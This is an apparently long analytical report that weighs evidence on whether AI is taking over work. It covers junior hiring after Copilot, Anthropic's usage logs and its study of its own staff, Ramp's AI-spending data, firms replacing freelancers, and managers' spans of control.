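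Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firms avoids part of the problem, because a firm's overall growth affects both groups. Both sources show that juniors have fallen behind seniors at firms that adopted AI. But these firms were already adding senior staff unusually fast before ChatGPT, so the gap isn't all due to AI.

The Danish study found no such difference between workplaces, but its average across eleven occupations could hide a fall confined to junior programmers. Danish employers also chose whether to encourage chatbots, so the workplaces that encouraged them may have been growing faster, which could have hidden a fall in hiring.

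### How far the Copilot result extends

The version of Copilot in the study completed lines of code and answered programmers' questions in a chat window. Coding agents, which can carry out a whole task on their own, became common only after June 2025, when the data end. They could take over more of the junior work and some of the senior work. Hiring could also recover if managers expected more from the early tools than they got, or if companies that stopped training beginners run short of experienced engineers.

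The companies are also much larger than most employers. A small software firm might use cheaper programming to take on more projects and hire more people, but the study provides no evidence on whether this happens.

The study also can't measure how many jobs were lost across the economy. Junior programmers whom a large company doesn't hire may find work elsewhere, and *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) mentions anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. But companies that adopt AI may also take business from competitors, which then hire fewer people. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* reports that a Federal Reserve study estimated a total shortfall of about 500,000 programming jobs over three years, but adds that many of the people affected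 probably found work in related fields.

The Copilot study came late for an early warning. It appeared in November 2026, and its data stop 17 months earlier. Researchers could repeat the method for newer tools, because many business software companies sell upgrades through contracts with scheduled reviews. But the researchers would need the vendors' cooperation, since only a vendor has both the review dates and the list of customers that bought the tool.

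## What do AI usage logs reveal?

When someone sends a request to a chatbot or gives a whole task to an AI agent, the AI developer's servers log the request and the response. These logs show which tasks people give to AI, which sales records don't. GitHub's sales records, for example, show which companies bought Copilot, but not what their programmers used it for. A developer can see from its logs within days that AI is doing a piece of work, but not whether a person used to do that work or whether anyone would otherwise have done it.

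### How a conversation becomes a statistic

Anthropic publishes figures from its logs in its Anthropic Economic Index reports. The fifth report used a sample of one million conversations, according to The Decoder. Some came from Claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude, and the rest came through Anthropic's *application programming interface* (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to Claude without anyone typing. Anthropic treats Claude.ai as a record of consumer use and the API as mostly a record of business use.

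Anthropic explains that Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each anonymised transcript, and the economists who compile the index don't see individual conversations. The questions cover how complex the task was, how much freedom the user gave the AI, whether the AI succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. Claude also picks the closest match from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. Another label separates *automation*, where the user delegates the task, from *augmentation*, where the user learns something, works through several drafts or asks for feedback.

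Suppose a clerk at the invoice company pastes an invoice and its order into Claude and asks for a list of the differences. The conversation matches a bookkeeping task and counts as automation. If the clerk instead asks why the totals disagree and tries out several explanations, the same task counts as augmentation.

The labels are based only on the transcript. If the clerk checks every line of the answer against the paper invoice, the conversation still counts as automation, because the checking doesn't appear in the transcript. The person behind a conversation matched to a bookkeeping task also may not be a bookkeeper. A café owner who asks Claude to check a supplier's bill adds to the same total, even if the café could never afford a clerk.

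### What the Economic Index has found

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses of its API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of uses on Claude.ai. Anthropic linked the high figure to the "programmatic nature" of API traffic. When a program sends one request and receives one answer, the transcript contains no back-and-forth, so it looks like delegation even if an employee checks every answer in another program. The 77% therefore doesn't measure the share of business tasks that no longer need a person.

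Augmentation rose from 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, and Anthropic found that it also rose slightly in API traffic. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that automation fell sharply in the same API data, and attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. If reclassification can change the automation share that much, a change in that share is weak evidence that businesses have changed what they delegate.

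The shares also shift when people move between products. Coding is still the largest use of Claude, at 35%, but it is moving to the API, where the coding agent Claude Code accounts for a growing share. For example, if 40 of every 100 chats are about code, and users delegate in 70% of those and 35% of the others, the automation share is 49%. If half the coding chats then move to the API, the share among the remaining chats drops to 44%, even though users delegate as much as before.

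People are using Claude for a wider range of work. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 19% three months later. In the API data, PPC Land highlights automated trading and market operations, in which software monitors positions, proposes investments and informs traders. People take little part in the individual exchanges, and Anthropic associates that pattern with earlier effects on the occupations concerned.

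The most useful early warning may be a task moving from chat to the API, because a company that has written software to send every invoice to an AI model automatically has made AI part of how it pays suppliers, while an employee who pastes invoices into a chat window may only be experimenting.

Anthropic made such changes easier to follow in June 2026, when it began sampling conversations often enough to show hourly patterns, labelling what each one produced, and giving monthly figures for the API separately from those for its chat and Cowork products. In April it had also started surveying users about their jobs, because it could learn little from the logs about what happens outside a session.

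### From tasks to occupations

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) used the logs to estimate which occupations AI has reached. Their measure, *observed exposure*, adjusts a theoretical estimate of exposure for how people use Claude, giving more weight to work-related uses and to automated ones. The New York Fed used the same measure in its test of job adverts.

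Suppose invoice clerks spend 50% of their time matching invoices, 30% writing letters to suppliers and 20% on the phone, and AI could do everything but the phone calls. Their theoretical exposure is 80%. If people delegate the matching to Claude but write the letters with its help, and a shared task counts half as much as a delegated one, observed exposure is 50% plus half of 30%, or 65%. If nobody used Claude for the letters, observed exposure would be 50%.

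According to *The Entry-Level Signal*, AI could in theory do 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure was only 33%. Part of this gap is work that employers haven't handed over to AI, and part is work people do with ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, which doesn't appear in Claude's logs.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations with workers in occupations that score zero for exposure. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the exposed workers since ChatGPT's release, according to TechInformed. But the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations fell by about 14% relative to the zero-score occupations, with no such fall among workers over 25.

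The 14% figure is barely statistically significant, and Massenkoff and McCrory offer several other explanations for it. Some of the people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or chosen a different occupation. The figure also relies on household survey answers from one month to the next, so someone who describes the same job differently the second time can be counted as having changed jobs. The objections to the ADP gap based on interest rates and education apply here too, because the comparison is again between mostly office jobs and mostly manual ones. Anthropic corrected the paper three days after publishing it because one chart had swapped the labels on the two groups, and so showed hiring slowing in the wrong occupations.

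Anthropic presents the measure as an early-warning system. According to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory wanted to build it before large effects appeared, hoping to identify disruption more reliably than a later analysis could. This reasoning is sound, because a list of exposed occupations drawn up in March 2026 can't have been adjusted to fit what happens to employment in 2027. In July 2026, McCrory wrote that Anthropic still didn't see a significant impact of AI on the US labour market (Fortune, 2026).

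### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

The Economic Index doesn't include payroll data, so it can't link AI use to hiring. Anthropic can do so for its own staff. For *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers and colleagues combined logs of agent use with employment records, calendars, Slack communication patterns, interviewers' scorecards and output counts for several jobs. They also interviewed 17 employees.

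Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. In non-technical departments, they remained about a quarter of hires. If the company had come to prefer experienced people in general, the junior share of hires would probably have fallen there too.

The timing also suggests AI played a part. According to the study, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), adverts for juniors fell particularly sharply after December 2025. In January, core technical teams began talking about needing fewer juniors, and by April engineering and research teams were putting less emphasis on hiring them. One employee said a new model had greatly helped performance engineers, who make software run faster, and that "it basically overnight changed what we were looking for".

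All of these figures are shares, and the company tripled in size within a year. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) states that junior technical hiring fell by two-thirds, but only its share of technical hiring fell that much. Technical hiring kept growing, so the number of junior recruits fell by less than two-thirds, and perhaps not at all. For example, 27% of 100 hires and 9% of 300 hires are both 27 people.

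Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's staff. If that change and the tripling of total headcount happened over the same period as the fall in the junior share, the number of junior technical staff rose by more than 80% while the number of more senior technical staff tripled. If juniors had kept their 21% share of the same technical workforce, Anthropic would have employed 50% more of them. The difference represents hires the company avoided while every headcount figure was rising.

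Output per person rose in every job for which Dominguez gives figures.

| Job | What the company counts | Level compared with December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Commits (saved changes to shared code) | 5.1 times |
| Data scientists | Database queries | 3.1 times |
| Legal staff | Contracts | 3.1 times |
| Salespeople | Deals | 1.7 times |
| Recruiters | Hires | 1.4 times |

Not all of this is due to AI. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly over the same months, and salespeople close more deals when demand is high. Wilmers and colleagues therefore compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't, dating adoption from the first month in which an engineer ran at least five agent sessions. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they found that engineers' output rose quickly after adoption. But the engineers chose when to adopt, and some may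 have started using agents because they were about to begin a large coding project, which could have raised their output anyway.

The researchers also checked whether agents were increasing output by writing worse code. They compared agent-written and handwritten code from the same engineer, in the same month and folder, and found no significant difference in how much of it engineers deleted or reversed within 90 days. This suggests that agents don't make more of the mistakes that engineers notice quickly, but the comparison would miss faults that take longer to surface, and engineers may give agents the easier changes.

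Some of the changes did not show up in headcount. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a team that wrote short texts for Anthropic's products, such as the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 the team began using AI to write them, and its members moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Nobody left the team, and no vacancy went unfilled.

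### What an agent hour measures

By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and in the research departments the ratio was 19 to one. Wilmers and colleagues add up the agents' running time in interactive sessions, which an employee directs, and exclude waits longer than 30 minutes. Three agents running at the same time for an hour count as three hours. The researchers estimate employee hours by assuming that everyone works 40 hours a week. If employees work 50 hours, the company-wide ratio drops from 6 to 4.8.

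Accounts differ on when agents overtook people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, gives May 2026. The study gives March, and 华尔街见闻 and Dominguez both explain that this date counts interactive agents and autonomous ones, which run without an employee directing them. March is therefore the right date for all agents together. The May date may refer to interactive agents alone, which can't have overtaken people before March. The six-to-one ratio excludes autonomous agents, so the ratio for all agents must be higher.

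Agent hours measure how long software ran. If a new model does in ten minutes what the old one did in an hour, agent hours fall by five-sixths even though AI does the same amount of work. An agent that spends a night retrying a failed test logs eight hours without achieving anything. Agent hours are also a poor guide to the number of human hours saved. The invoice company's system might do in two hours what used to take four clerks a month.

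The six hours may also include time that agents spent waiting for a person to reply, which made up about 80% of interactive sessions. The 30-minute rule excludes long gaps, such as a session left open overnight, but it may leave shorter pauses in. If every pause was shorter than 30 minutes and counted in full, interactive agents actually ran for only a fifth of the six hours, or 1.2 hours, which would put them barely ahead of the staff. If none of the waiting was counted, they ran for all six hours. Another company that copied the measure but treated pauses differently could get a figure several times higher or lower from the same logs.

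### People as the bottleneck

Agents wait because they produce more than people can deal with. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need just to read their agents' output, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
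|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent 40 hours only reading would get through less than a tenth of this text. Much of it probably doesn't need to be read, because agents write a lot of intermediate text before they reach a result. But there is still too much for engineers to review in full, so approval can easily become a formality.

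Employees have responded by managing their agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call *meta-work*. One engineer has an agent that sorts requests from other agents. Other employees write plans for groups of agents, build monitoring dashboards or have one agent review another's work. The number of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company is larger.

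Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but it is a share of sessions. If a person spends half the week in Claude sessions and 22% of that time on meta-work, meta-work takes up 11% of the week. The figures come from an automatic classifier that judged a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries. With a sample that large, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the classifier could be wrong about what counts as managing work and what counts as doing it.

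Hochstein, who writes about software failures, points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Unlike a clerk, an agent isn't paid while it waits, so if it finishes a job in five minutes and then waits an hour for an answer, the company may lose very little. The 80% figure is good evidence that people set the pace of the work, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would get five times as much useful work from agents that never had to wait.

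Hochstein also quotes an engineer who compares the agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. If agents learned to ask only when it mattered, waiting time would fall, and so might the number of people needed to supervise them. Work with the agents of 2026 is limited by how much attention people can give them, but that limit may not protect jobs for long.

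### Would other companies look like this?

Critics have questioned why Anthropic published the study, which appeared when the company was expected to list on the stock market as early as November. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the study was written from the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares" and that no outside auditor had assessed it. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covered earlier Anthropic research, also noted that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary.

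Outsiders can't check the figures because Anthropic published summary charts without the underlying data. It also chose which measures to report. Its motive to exaggerate doesn't make the figures wrong, but it makes checking them important. Some of the study is awkward for the company. Wilmers and colleagues concede that nothing Anthropic is doing for its staff directly addresses the fall in junior hiring. Its efforts include share ownership, moves to other departments and an internal system for spotting jobs at risk. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "shortsighted" to hire fewer beginners while shifting software work to AI.

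It is harder to judge whether the results apply elsewhere than whether they are honest. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the whole economy because it has built its work around AI. But it also makes the AI, employs an unusually large share of programmers and is growing at a rate few companies ever reach. By the staffing arithmetic used for the 1,000-person team, a company whose workload triples in a year while 15% of its staff leave could hand 72% of its work to AI before it had to lay anyone off, compared with 19% for the team growing at 5%. Anthropic keeps creating new departments, so it can move people there when their work disappears. A mature insurer with the same agents would run out of other jobs for its staff much sooner.

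Anthropic's interviews at 58 customer companies also found reduced hiring and few layoffs, but Anthropic was again studying its own product. A bank or retailer publishing the same measures, defined in the same way, would be a better test.

### How useful are logs as an early sign?

Usage logs have two advantages over every other signal discussed so far. They record AI doing the work, whereas a missing job advert may have many causes, and they are available almost immediately. Anthropic published its March 2026 index within weeks of taking the sample, while the Copilot study's data were 17 months old when it appeared.

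The main weakness of logs is that they don't show whether AI has taken over existing work or is doing new work. Suppose the invoice company's twelve clerks used to check 12,000 invoices a month, and its log shows that an AI system now checks 4,000. The log would be the same in three different cases. If the company still receives 12,000, the clerks have lost a third of their work. If it now receives 16,000, they are as busy as before, and the AI is doing work that four new recruits might have done. If the 4,000 are old invoices that the company would never have paid anyone to check, the AI has replaced nobody.

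People commonly use AI for work that was not being done before. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that they were using AI for tasks they had previously neglected. Counting AI tasks in usage logs would therefore overstate how much existing work AI has taken over, by an unknown amount.

Each developer's logs also cover only its own products. If the invoice company switched from Claude to ChatGPT, its AI use would disappear from Anthropic's logs and appear in OpenAI's, even if its total use stayed the same. Adding the developers' figures together would solve this only if the developers defined tasks, delegation and agent hours in the same way.

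Better labels would help, because "automation" covers both trivial requests and cases where people hand their judgement to the AI. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic classified whether the person or the AI made the decisions in each session. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. These measures are closer to the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* than a count of tasks is. But even a session in which the AI made every decision may not have displaced anyone, since it could be a hobby project.

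How early usage logs give warning depends on which measure an observer picks. At Anthropic, job adverts for juniors fell sharply from December 2025, but agent hours didn't overtake human hours until March 2026, so anyone waiting for that milestone would have been at least three months late. Agent use had been growing before then, and a rise in delegated coding tasks might have given some warning. But the managers who stopped looking for juniors were reacting to what a new model could do, before agents had logged those hours.

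An employer can learn much more from usage logs than an outsider can, because it also knows its workload and staffing plan. The invoice company could record each month how many invoices arrived, how many the AI checked without help and how many clerks it had budgeted for. If the AI's share rises, the number of invoices holds steady and the number of budgeted clerks falls, the company has good evidence that AI is taking over the work, perhaps a year or more before the fourth clerk leaves.

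## What does spending on AI reveal?

AI developers keep their usage logs private, but every bill they send appears in the customer's accounts and in the records of whichever company handles the customer's payments. Economists can therefore study AI spending across thousands of firms and several developers without asking the developers for data. The figures come out within weeks. But they are in dollars, and AI prices changed so much in 2026 that the same spending could buy very different amounts of work.

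### Subscriptions, metered use and built-in AI

Companies mostly buy AI in one of three forms. A subscription costs a fixed sum per employee per month, however much the employee uses it. Metered access is charged by the token, so the bill grows with use. Built-in AI comes as part of other software, such as an accounting package that reads invoices, often at a single price for everything.

Metered spending is the kind of AI spending most likely to reflect delegated work. If the invoice company's payment system sends every invoice to an AI model, each one adds to the bill, whereas a chatbot subscription for a clerk costs the same whether the clerk uses it for one invoice or a thousand. But a large metered bill can also come from people working alongside AI, because programmers who discuss their code with an agent all day may pay by the token too.

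AI built into ordinary software could take over a lot of office work without outsiders noticing. A firm with twelve clerks is more likely to buy invoice software than to write its own, and a payments company would see only the usual payment to the vendor. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, warns that a widely used spending index misses free tools and AI built into other software. Spending can also change because vendors change how they charge. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that GitHub moved Copilot to usage-based billing, so a customer's metered spending could jump even if its programmers worked as before.

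### Who can see the spending

The index that FRED Blog describes comes from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses. Ramp has data on more than 70,000 firms and counts AI subscriptions, coding agents, API tokens and rented computing power, according to TechInformed. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8% of these firms paid for AI in October 2026.

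The US Census Bureau gets a much lower figure from its survey of businesses. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a panel of 1.2 million. In the two weeks to 4 October, 24.6% of businesses with employees had used AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

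Firms can use AI without paying for it, so if both sources covered the same firms, Ramp's figure should be lower than the Census Bureau's. Size explains part of the gap, because the Census figure counts a three-person café the same as a large bank. But even among firms with 250 or more employees, only about 41% told the Census Bureau they used AI. Ramp's customers probably differ in other ways too. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) says its Ramp sample probably leans towards technology-minded firms and office work. FRED Blog's statement that more than half of all businesses pay for AI is therefore supported only for Ramp's customers.

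Ramp's figure is much higher than the government's, but the two rose by similar amounts. In March, Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put its own figure at 50.4% and the government's at 18.9%. By October, both had risen by about six percentage points, although Ramp had adjusted its method in between.

The Census question has changed twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of businesses said yes. When the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, the share jumped to about 17%. In October 2026 a presidential order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

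The Bureau has also asked how AI affected a business's total employment over six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). These are probably percentages of AI users, not of all firms, because two years earlier 5.4% reported a change when only about 5% of firms used AI. A company that avoided hiring as it grew could truthfully answer "no change".

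Company accounts are less useful, because firms usually include AI in larger categories such as software or research. Executives sometimes volunteer comparisons between AI and staff costs. The chief executive of the start-up Mercor says it spends more on tokens for its internal agents than on staff (Bellan, 2026, *‘AI-pilled’ firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI*). One executive at Nvidia said that computing now costs more than his employees' salaries. Nvidia makes AI chips, though, and some of that computing may go on research that no employee could have done by hand.

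Most of AI developers' business revenue comes from a few heavy users. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the money going to OpenAI and Anthropic. If that 1% spent a quarter more, revenue from businesses would rise by 20%, the same as if the other 99% doubled their spending.

### The latest figures

Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October 2026, to a new peak. The table compares spending per employee with the figures in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, from June.

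| Firms | June report, per employee per month | October 2026, per employee per month |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 |
| Top 1% | $7,449 | About $10,200 |

In June, even the top 1% spent less than half an engineer's typical monthly salary on AI per employee. Small monthly changes in this group's spending mean little. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported a 9.7% fall in August, from $7,976 to $7,205, but Ramp had just raised its July figure from about $7,400 because more transactions had arrived. Compared with the original July figure, the fall would have been less than 3%.

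Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, the most interesting change for anyone looking for signs that AI is taking over work. Kharazian suggests that companies may be using AI to run their customer service chatbots, which would mean AI is answering questions that people used to answer. But Ramp introduced the department figures only in November, and spending is so concentrated that a few large customers could have caused the whole rise. A good next step would be to check whether the same firms have stopped hiring support staff.

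Ramp's data also show when firms use AI. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Agents working around the clock would push the token share towards one-seventh, or 14.3%. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

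That is good evidence against the fully automated "software factories" that some technology executives describe, but weak evidence against absorption. If the invoice company's suppliers send their invoices on weekdays, an AI system that processes them without human help will also use few tokens on Sundays. An employee can also start an agent on Tuesday morning and leave it to do work that would once have gone to a colleague. Even with a smaller share, Sunday use rose if total token use grew by more than 56% over the period.

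### How much work does a dollar buy?

The link between spending and work has three parts:

spending = tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Suppose the invoice company's AI system checks 4,000 invoices a month and uses 5,000 tokens for each. At the $0.68 per million tokens that Ramp's customers were paying on average in early September, the tokens cost $13.60 a month. A vendor would charge far more for a finished product, but the tokens needed to do the work of four clerks could cost this little. The median firm's $16.32 per employee is therefore poor evidence that AI does little work there.

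Changes in spending are just as hard to interpret. If the price of tokens halves and the company uses three times as many, its spending rises by only 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). If the price stays the same but a new version of the system uses five times as many tokens because it rereads each supplier's past correspondence before approving an invoice, spending rises fivefold. The system may make fewer mistakes, but it still checks 4,000 invoices and hasn't taken over any more work.

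The average price that Ramp's customers paid fell by 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 per million tokens to $0.68, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices. The average also falls when firms switch to cheaper models, which some had made the default for all staff. In October it dropped another 21%, while spending on OpenAI's tokens rose by 2.1% and spending on Anthropic's rose by 0.5%. If the average price fell by 21% at both developers, their customers used nearly 30% more tokens than in September. How much more work the AI did depends on how many tokens each task took, which payment records don't include.

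### When staff run up the bill

Employers can also inflate the figures by rewarding AI use. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and tracked their token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Some employees responded by running agents on pointless tasks. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon closed the leaderboard, and an executive told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." In *The Pulse*, Gergely reports similar behaviour at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

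This *tokenmaxxing* distorts usage logs as well as spending, because the logs record pointless tasks in the same way as useful ones. It is a particular problem in engineering, where most of the money is spent and many of the targets apply.

Spending can also fall while AI is doing as much work as before. Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code in four months and then capped employees' use. An executive said the cost was getting "harder to justify". A cap like that would lower spending whether it only cut wasteful use or returned some work to people.

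### From freelancers to AI

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used Ramp's payment records to test whether firms are replacing freelancers with AI. Online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr are a good place to look for this, because clients can stop hiring there without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's customers described similar cuts in interviews, but Ramp's records show actual payments.

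The study followed firms from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. It included only firms that paid a freelance marketplace in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and were still active Ramp customers at the end. Stevens counted payments to seven marketplaces and two AI providers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The study left out Google and Microsoft because payments for their AI were too hard to separate from payments for their other products.

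| Share of the firms' total spending | Late 2021 | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance marketplaces | 0.66% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% | 2.85% | 5.98% |

The 2026 figures come from an update in *What the jobs report won't show* (Moretti, 2026), which adds that 58.5% of the firms using freelancers in 2022 had stopped completely.

To look for cause and effect, Stevens sorted firms into four groups by how much of their spending went to freelancers in the second quarter of 2022. He expected the firms that relied on freelancers most to have the most to gain from AI, and used a form of difference-in-differences to compare the groups:

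share(i, t) = a(i) + g(t) + d(t) × E(i) + error

Here a(i) accounts for each firm's usual share, g(t) covers changes common to all firms in a quarter, and E(i) is the firm's group. The result is d(t), the extra change at firms that had relied more on freelancers. Stevens estimated d(t) separately for freelance spending and AI spending.

By the third quarter of 2025, the group most reliant on freelancers had cut their share of its spending by 15 percentage points relative to the least reliant group, and had raised AI's share by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that this group spent three cents more on AI for each dollar it cut from freelancers. The next group spent 30 cents more, and he thinks the true figure is between the two. The three-cent figure is approximate, since dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents.

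The study is stronger evidence that freelance spending collapsed than that AI replaced it at three cents on the dollar. Firms were in the top group because of what they spent in a single quarter. A firm that hired freelancers that spring to rebuild its website would probably have spent less later with or without AI. This would exaggerate the fall in freelance spending and make AI look cheaper than it was. Stevens also notes that the top group's freelance spending was already significantly higher in late 2021, so some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. The 58.5% figure has a similar problem, because some of any year's clients stop hiring freelancers within four years. The same count for clients from 2017 would show how many stopped before generative AI was available.

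The ratio also leaves out some costs of using AI, such as the wages of employees who write the instructions and check the results. On the other hand, most AI spending at these firms can't have replaced freelancers, because AI's share of spending rose about ten times as much as the freelance share fell from late 2021 to early 2026.

### Do heavy spenders employ fewer people?

Kharazian and colleagues linked Ramp's payment records to Revelio's workforce data for 21,559 American firms and found that the heaviest AI spenders grew faster than comparable firms. They dated adoption from the first of three consecutive months in which a firm spent at least $100 on AI. They classed the third of adopters that spent the most per employee in those three months as high-intensity, and the rest as low-intensity.

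Over the two years after adoption, high-intensity firms averaged 10.2% more employees than similar firms that adopted later, and 12.0% more entry-level employees. Low-intensity firms showed no clear change in headcount. Comparing adopters with later adopters should reduce selection bias, because firms that never bought AI were already growing more slowly.

Even so, AI is unlikely to have caused all of this growth. High-intensity firms initially spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month, about 0.3% of their average salary. Eighteen months after adoption, their headcount was 32% above the comparison group's. It seems more likely that firms about to expand bought more AI than that such a small expense made them a third larger. The two groups' headcounts also differed significantly in three of the eleven months checked before adoption. When the results were split by sector, the gain was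 statistically significant only in information, which includes software and media firms.

The results are consistent with the Copilot study, in which large companies hired fewer junior programmers. High-intensity firms averaged 27 employees, so a 10% gain is fewer than three people. Low-intensity firms averaged 193, and their entry-level share of staff fell by half a percentage point while the share in management and other senior roles rose. That change is small, but it is in the same direction as the Copilot result.

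Kharazian and colleagues say their findings counter predictions of broad job loss. The findings are weaker evidence on whether AI is taking over work, because the data don't include each firm's workload. A start-up that adds 10% to its staff while doubling its output may have avoided more hires than it made.

### Two better ratios

Comparing AI spending with payroll inside one function is more informative than the AI bill alone. Suppose each of the twelve clerks costs $5,000 and checks 1,000 invoices a month, and a vendor charges $1 for each invoice its AI handles. In the first row below, AI has taken over four clerks' work. Each later row makes one change to that situation.

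| Situation | Clerks' pay | AI bill | AI bill as a share of pay | Invoices handled by AI | Pay and outside fees per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces four clerks | $40,000 | $4,000 | 10% | 33% | $3.33 |
| AI's price halves and it replaces a fifth clerk | $35,000 | $2,500 | 7% | 42% | $2.92 |
| AI needs five times the tokens and the vendor passes on the cost | $40,000 | $20,000 | 50% | 33% | $3.33 |
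| A bookkeeping firm takes over four clerks' work for $20,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | 20% | 33% | $3.33 |

The ratio of AI spending to pay fails all three tests because it falls when AI takes over more work and rises when AI takes over none. The amount spent on pay and outside fees per invoice, which started at $5.00, changes in those tests only when AI's share of the work changes. This measure can still mislead, because a pay rise would increase it, and suppliers switching to electronic invoices would reduce it without any AI. A company would have better evidence that AI is taking over work if this amount fell while its AI bill, recalculated at last year's prices, rose.

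These calculations require the function's payroll, its workload, its payments to outside firms and its share of the AI bill. Usually only the employer has all four. Ramp can now see AI spending by department, and Revelio estimates salaries by role, so together they could do a rough version of the calculations for customer support, but they would still need to know how many enquiries each firm handles.

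The ratio of AI spending to contractor spending is easier to calculate, because both appear among a firm's payments to suppliers. For the firms in Stevens' study, the ratio rose from about 20 in the third quarter of 2025 to about 60 in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the rise came from AI spending doubling. Without that increase, the ratio would have reached only about 29. Much of the extra spending may have gone to programmers' coding agents, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that firms rushed to replace freelancers.

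The ratio is useful only if it compares spending on AI and on contractors for the same kind of work, such as translation. Tracking spending on contractors whose work AI can't do, such as cleaners, would also help, since a firm that is short of money may cut both kinds of contractor. Even then, the ratio would miss freelancers who use AI themselves and charge less. The client's contractor spending would fall and its AI spending would stay at zero, although AI was doing part of the work.

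## What do management layers and revenue per employee reveal?

A manager's *span of control* is the number of people who report directly to them. Suppose the manager of an invoice team has 12 direct reports, and an AI system takes over enough work to reduce that to eight. The head of the payroll team then retires for reasons unrelated to AI, and the company moves that team's five people under the invoice manager. Someone comparing the organisation charts from before and after both changes would see only that her span had grown from 12 to 13 and that the company had one fewer manager.

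### How the span sets the number of managers

With a span of five, meaning each manager supervises five people, a company with 1,000 front-line staff needs about 250 managers: 200 to supervise the staff, 40 to supervise those managers, eight above them and a couple more at the top. With a span of ten, it needs 111 managers, with 100 in the first layer, ten in the second and one at the top. For N front-line staff and a span of s, the total number of managers is roughly N/(s − 1).

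Doubling the span therefore removes more than half the managers but only 11% of all staff. A small increase removes many more managers where spans are narrow. Going from five direct reports to six removes about 50 managers, while going from ten to eleven removes about 11.

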